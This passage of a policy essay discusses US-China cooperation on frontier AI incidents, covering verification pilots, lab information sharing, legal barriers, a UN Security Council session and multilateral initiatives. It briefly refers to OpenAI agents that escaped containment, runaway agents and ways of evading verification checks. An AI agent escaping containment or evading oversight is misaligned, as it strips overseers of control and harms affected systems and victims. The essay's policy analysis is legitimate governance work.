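Those tools take years to develop, so governments that start only when they want such an agreement will start too late. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that verification would let both countries slow down without naive trust. Amodo develops such technology and would profit from the work, but independent Chinese and Western researchers also see a use for it. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest that verification could let the two countries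 cooperate on a wider range of risks.

Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes in which experts try to defeat the checks. The United States and China could begin with a hundred old chips in a third country that hold no secret models. Engineers from each side would take turns running undeclared agents while the other side watched the power meters and network taps. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could also help people who want to evade it, so the engineers should keep any successful evasion methods to themselves.

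## Bringing in companies, researchers and other countries

The engineers in such a pilot would come mostly from companies and universities, because neither government employs many people who have run thousands of agents at once. The two governments also depend on a company's records when its agents go wrong. The victims may be in countries such as Germany and Australia, which are not part of the channel between Washington and Beijing.

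### Asking the labs to police themselves

Before the September talks, the United States floated asking American and Chinese labs to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, a source briefed on the plans told Reuters (Chen, 2026, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). Neither government included the idea in the three sentences it published later that month.

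Sharing information about attackers would suit the labs fairly well. Suppose a gang plans a break-in through a stolen Anthropic account and writes its malware through a Moonshot account, so that each company sees only half of the operation. If Moonshot shared the network addresses used to reach its account, Anthropic could search for them in its own records, and both companies could remove an unwanted customer.

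Companies find it much harder to police accidents they caused themselves. OpenAI let its hacking test continue after the June alarm and kept quiet about the German wiki. A lab that judges its own accidents leniently will usually face no consequences unless a victim notices.

Beijing may also see the proposal as one-sided. Chinese developers already have to register and test their models, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Chen that the Chinese side worried about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. A blog affiliated with Chinese state media insisted that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to both countries' models.

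American and Chinese labs have signed the same safety commitments before. In Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese company now called Z.ai joined OpenAI, Anthropic and others in making voluntary commitments on frontier AI safety, including one to "work toward information sharing". No regular exchange between American and Chinese labs is publicly known to have followed.

Under American export rules, giving a foreign company certain technical information counts as an export, and the US government put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025. Published information is generally exempt, so OpenAI can publish an account of how its agents escaped, but it might need a licence to explain the details privately to Z.ai. Publishing works for lessons about containment, but it is a bad way to warn someone about an unpatched flaw.

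Chinese law has a similar effect. The 2021 rules on software flaws bar companies from giving details of an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. Moonshot could tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows but could not tell Anthropic, even if Anthropic's agents were about to find the same flaw.

Some of the labs now want to slow down together, but competition authorities normally punish rivals that agree to delay their products. Competition law is a smaller obstacle to exchanging attackers' addresses. A 2015 US law gave companies antitrust protection for exchanging technical details of cyber threats, but it did not cover agreements about when to release a model.

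The commercial barrier may be the hardest to remove. Anthropic already accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts. Criminals' fake accounts probably show much the same signs as distillers' accounts, so if Anthropic shared how it detects criminals, it would also teach Moonshot how to avoid detection. An exchange could work if the labs shared only results, such as addresses, stolen access keys and malware samples, and kept their detection methods to themselves. The labs would also have to manage without access to each other's strongest models. The analyst Paul Triolo, quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, says Chinese access to American models is now "politically radioactive" in Washington.

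### What the companies asked of the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met in Washington, France convened a UN Security Council session on AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face all spoke.

According to Roytburg, Amodei proposed that countries start with small agreements all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that he also wanted common standards for testing models and for dealing with loss of control and misuse. Putting verification before the alert system is odd, because an alert system needs much less trust and technology. The United States and China have already agreed to set up a channel without any means of inspection.

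Altman's requests were closer to what the two governments are doing. He asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and companies to share safety incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He said labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in the week before the session. They may have tested those models thoroughly, but outsiders can't tell from a promise to slow down when a company would do so.

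Delangue thought that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger danger than powerful AI itself. He argued for open models, which his company hosts. Each of the three argued for what suits his business. Roytburg points out that extensive testing and verification are easiest for a few well-funded companies, and two such companies were asking for them. The requests may still be right, but the companies' interest in them is a good reason to let smaller developers help write the standards.

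Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created, told the UN Security Council that it faced a threat no member could contain alone, Reuters reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He called for governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Licensing would go further than anything the companies requested, and Trump's executive order in June had ruled out mandatory licensing in the United States.

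The governments' replies showed how little the Council could do, since the United States, China and Russia can each veto its resolutions. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, rejected any "new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technological cliques and unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony".

According to Xinhua, Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and wanted any dialogue to be intergovernmental and run by consensus. In UN usage, "intergovernmental" generally means that companies and civil society are not invited, as David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology explains in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Intergovernmental talks about OpenAI's agents would leave out OpenAI, the only party that knows what the agents did.

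### What researchers' talks have produced

The Brookings Institution in Washington and the security-studies centre at Tsinghua University hold the longest-running unofficial talks on AI and security between the two countries. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two institutions have met 14 times since October 2019 and that each side has published research reports, including three on the meaning of AI terms. Other unofficial groups produced the 2025 consensus document on systemic risks and the scientists' red lines.

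The work on vocabulary was needed, even if three reports in seven years may seem like little, because the September texts use two names for the technology and do not define an incident. The governments apparently did not use the reports.

Edelman, a former official who has taken part in the Brookings talks, says that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every question. Outsiders can try out ideas, and governments can later adopt them or deny any connection. Ryan Hass of Brookings, also a former official, says that some rounds of talks seem to achieve nothing before a later one suddenly makes progress. He calls the official Geneva meeting of 2024 "shambolic" and blames poor preparation, a problem that unofficial talks can help fix.

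The clearest link between the unofficial talks and the governments is Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI. Chen reported that Mundie sounded out Chinese counterparts on Washington's proposals before the September talks. The former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd wrote that the mixed group of officials and experts who met in Beijing in August had also discussed AI guardrails.

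What the governments did also resembles what the researchers proposed. In an essay her centre published in June, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua recommended better communication about major AI incidents and joint discussion of safety testing. The incident channel and Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices followed within months. This is weak evidence of influence, since executives and think tanks were making the same suggestions. These talks are useful to governments because they are deniable, but that also makes it nearly impossible to show what the talks have achieved.

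The risks of travel and prosecution limit who can take part. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they would give away secrets. The US State Department has warned Americans that China sometimes stops foreigners from leaving. Scientists in America also remember the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme from 2018 to 2022 under which prosecutors charged several academics over their links to China. Some of those cases collapsed, but only after badly disrupting the defendants' careers.

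These risks are greatest for the people the talks need most, the engineers at the labs. An engineer who recently contained a swarm of agents knows more about such incidents than a retired ambassador, but also has more secrets to keep and more to lose. Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao lists think tanks, scholars and retired military officers as the people who can keep such discussions going, and does not mention lab engineers. Without them, an unofficial group can write a sensible paper about incident reporting but may not know which alarms a lab's staff ignore.

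Meeting in a third country helps somewhat. Edelman and Xiao appeared on stage together at a UN conference on AI and security in Geneva in the summer of 2026. A Swiss venue protects participants from arrest by the other side, but they may still face suspicion at home. Each government could reduce that suspicion by approving a list of subjects, such as test networks and shutdown procedures, that its engineers may discuss without asking permission each time.

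### Five attempts to include other countries

Governments and the UN have tried several times to organise a wider group, but most of these efforts leave out the United States, China or both.

| Initiative | Members | Commitments | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding members by November 2026, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan | cooperate on AI, widen access to it and make it safe | no | yes, as host |
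| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | nine countries and the European Union at its launch in November 2024 | share research and develop ways to test advanced models | yes, at launch | no |
| Carolina Principles (September 2026) | countries at a G20 meeting | discourage rules written specifically for AI | yes, as host | yes |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (November 2026) | six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies | outside testing "where appropriate"; shared alerts about serious incidents | no, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed | no |
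| UN Secretary-General's call (November 2026) | none yet; addressed to all countries | agree on a global framework with independent oversight within a year | rejects global AI governance | wants the UN at the centre of AI governance |

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Belarus, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). No major Western democracy has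 joined.

WAICO's members want AI at least as much as they want protection from it. Its objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). In November, China's Foreign Ministry said that the organisation would focus on practical help and training for developing countries. China had just become the first member to ratify the agreement and was still setting up the organisation, Xinhua reported. WAICO could eventually teach a health ministry in Togo how to secure its computers, but it is a less likely place for Washington and Beijing to discuss a runaway agent.

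Unlike WAICO, the safety institutes' network has technical experts but no Chinese member. MacCarthy and Schonander regret China's exclusion and see the network as a possible model for widening the US-China talks, because it connects specialists without regulating anyone. They would keep WAICO separate, along with an American-led coalition to shape AI rules that was suggested at a G7 meeting.

Both countries have endorsed only one of these texts, the Carolina Principles, which oppose rules. Chen reports that China signed them at a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina, about three weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. China already has detailed AI rules of its own, so its signature probably reflects its wish for a smooth visit more than its plans for regulation. Even so, a Chinese negotiator who proposes a binding rule on agents can now expect Americans to quote the Principles in reply.

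The Paris Call is the most relevant to agents because companies that run them have signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to share alerts about serious incidents, although the US government has not joined. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that Google and Meta did not sign. No Chinese lab is known to have joined, so Moonshot, for example, would need another channel to share an alert.

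UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on 23 November for the world to agree on AI oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN is the only one of these venues that nearly every country already belongs to. But two months earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A framework that leaves out American labs would miss most of the strongest models.

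### Starting with two countries or with many

The best argument for starting with only the United States and China is speed. Edelman says that if national governments struggle to keep up with AI, international organisations may struggle more. He expects US-China talks to keep leading the global discussion because the two countries have the most to gain and the most to lose. They can test a channel immediately without asking anybody else, whereas a UN text that took a year would arrive after several more generations of models had been released.

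Amodei has instead called for a coalition of democracies that would secure AI supply chains, coordinate on risks, share benefits and resist AI-enabled repression, according to ANI's *AI risks are here, time for tough rules*. Such a group would agree more easily on testing and could share more secrets. But it would leave out China, and Chinese agents and open-weight models would still reach its members' computers.

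One reason to involve many countries is that agents can harm any of them. If an American agent disrupts a port in Brazil, the channel between Washington and Beijing does not help. Other countries also control places where agents run, such as the data centres in Malaysia and Thailand that rent chips to Chinese companies. A duty to identify an agent's operator fails if the country hosting the computers has not agreed to it.

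Separate lines between every pair of countries would be impractical, since the 38 members of WAICO alone would need 703 of them (38 × 37 / 2). If each country instead named one office in a shared directory, those members would need only 38 entries. The UN opened such a directory for cyber incidents in 2024, and governments could use it for agents without negotiating a new organisation. An entry for Australia might have kept OpenAI's warning from sitting in a public inbox for a night and a day.

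Poorer countries have a more basic objection, which is that safety can become a reason to keep technology from them. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that a safety agenda could turn into "technological exclusion" if a few countries set the pace at the frontier while restrictions hold others back. He said decisions about the risks "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals", according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO, and its complaint suits China's campaign against American chip controls. The complaint also has a factual basis, since Washington's June order cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models, and a bank in Karachi could not simply buy access to Mythos.

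Only some safety rules exclude other countries. Pakistan loses nothing if an American company must stop an agent that causes harm and help the victim. But under a licensing system, or a required wait of 60 to 90 days between models, countries that import their AI would get new models later without having had a vote on the rule. The delay can also protect them. A hospital in Lahore that takes months to install security patches is safer if the next model capable of hacking comes out later.

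The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty addressed a similar complaint with a bargain that let countries that gave up nuclear weapons keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Some people at the Geneva conference wanted an AI version of the agency that inspects nuclear sites. Edelman finds the idea clear but notes that private companies largely invented AI, so governments have no monopoly to bargain with. Governments could still offer help with patches, defensive tools and testing in return for cooperation on incidents. Without an offer like this, many countries will see little reason to enforce rules that Washington and Beijing wrote for them.

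Sun insists that US-Chinese cooperation is not meant to create a "G2" that runs AI for everyone else. He would extend the Lima principle first to Britain, France and Russia, and then take it to the UN. Washington and Beijing could do the same for agents by publishing the form they use for incident notices and letting other countries adopt it.

The G20 may be the easiest place to start, since the United States, China, Germany and Australia all belong to it, though Pakistan does not. Britain will chair it in 2027, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that he wants a single set of global standards for safe AI development. Kratsios has already rejected new global structures, so Miliband is unlikely to get that much. The G20 could instead ask each member to name one office that answers reports about stray agents, which would require little more of the United States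 than it has already promised China.
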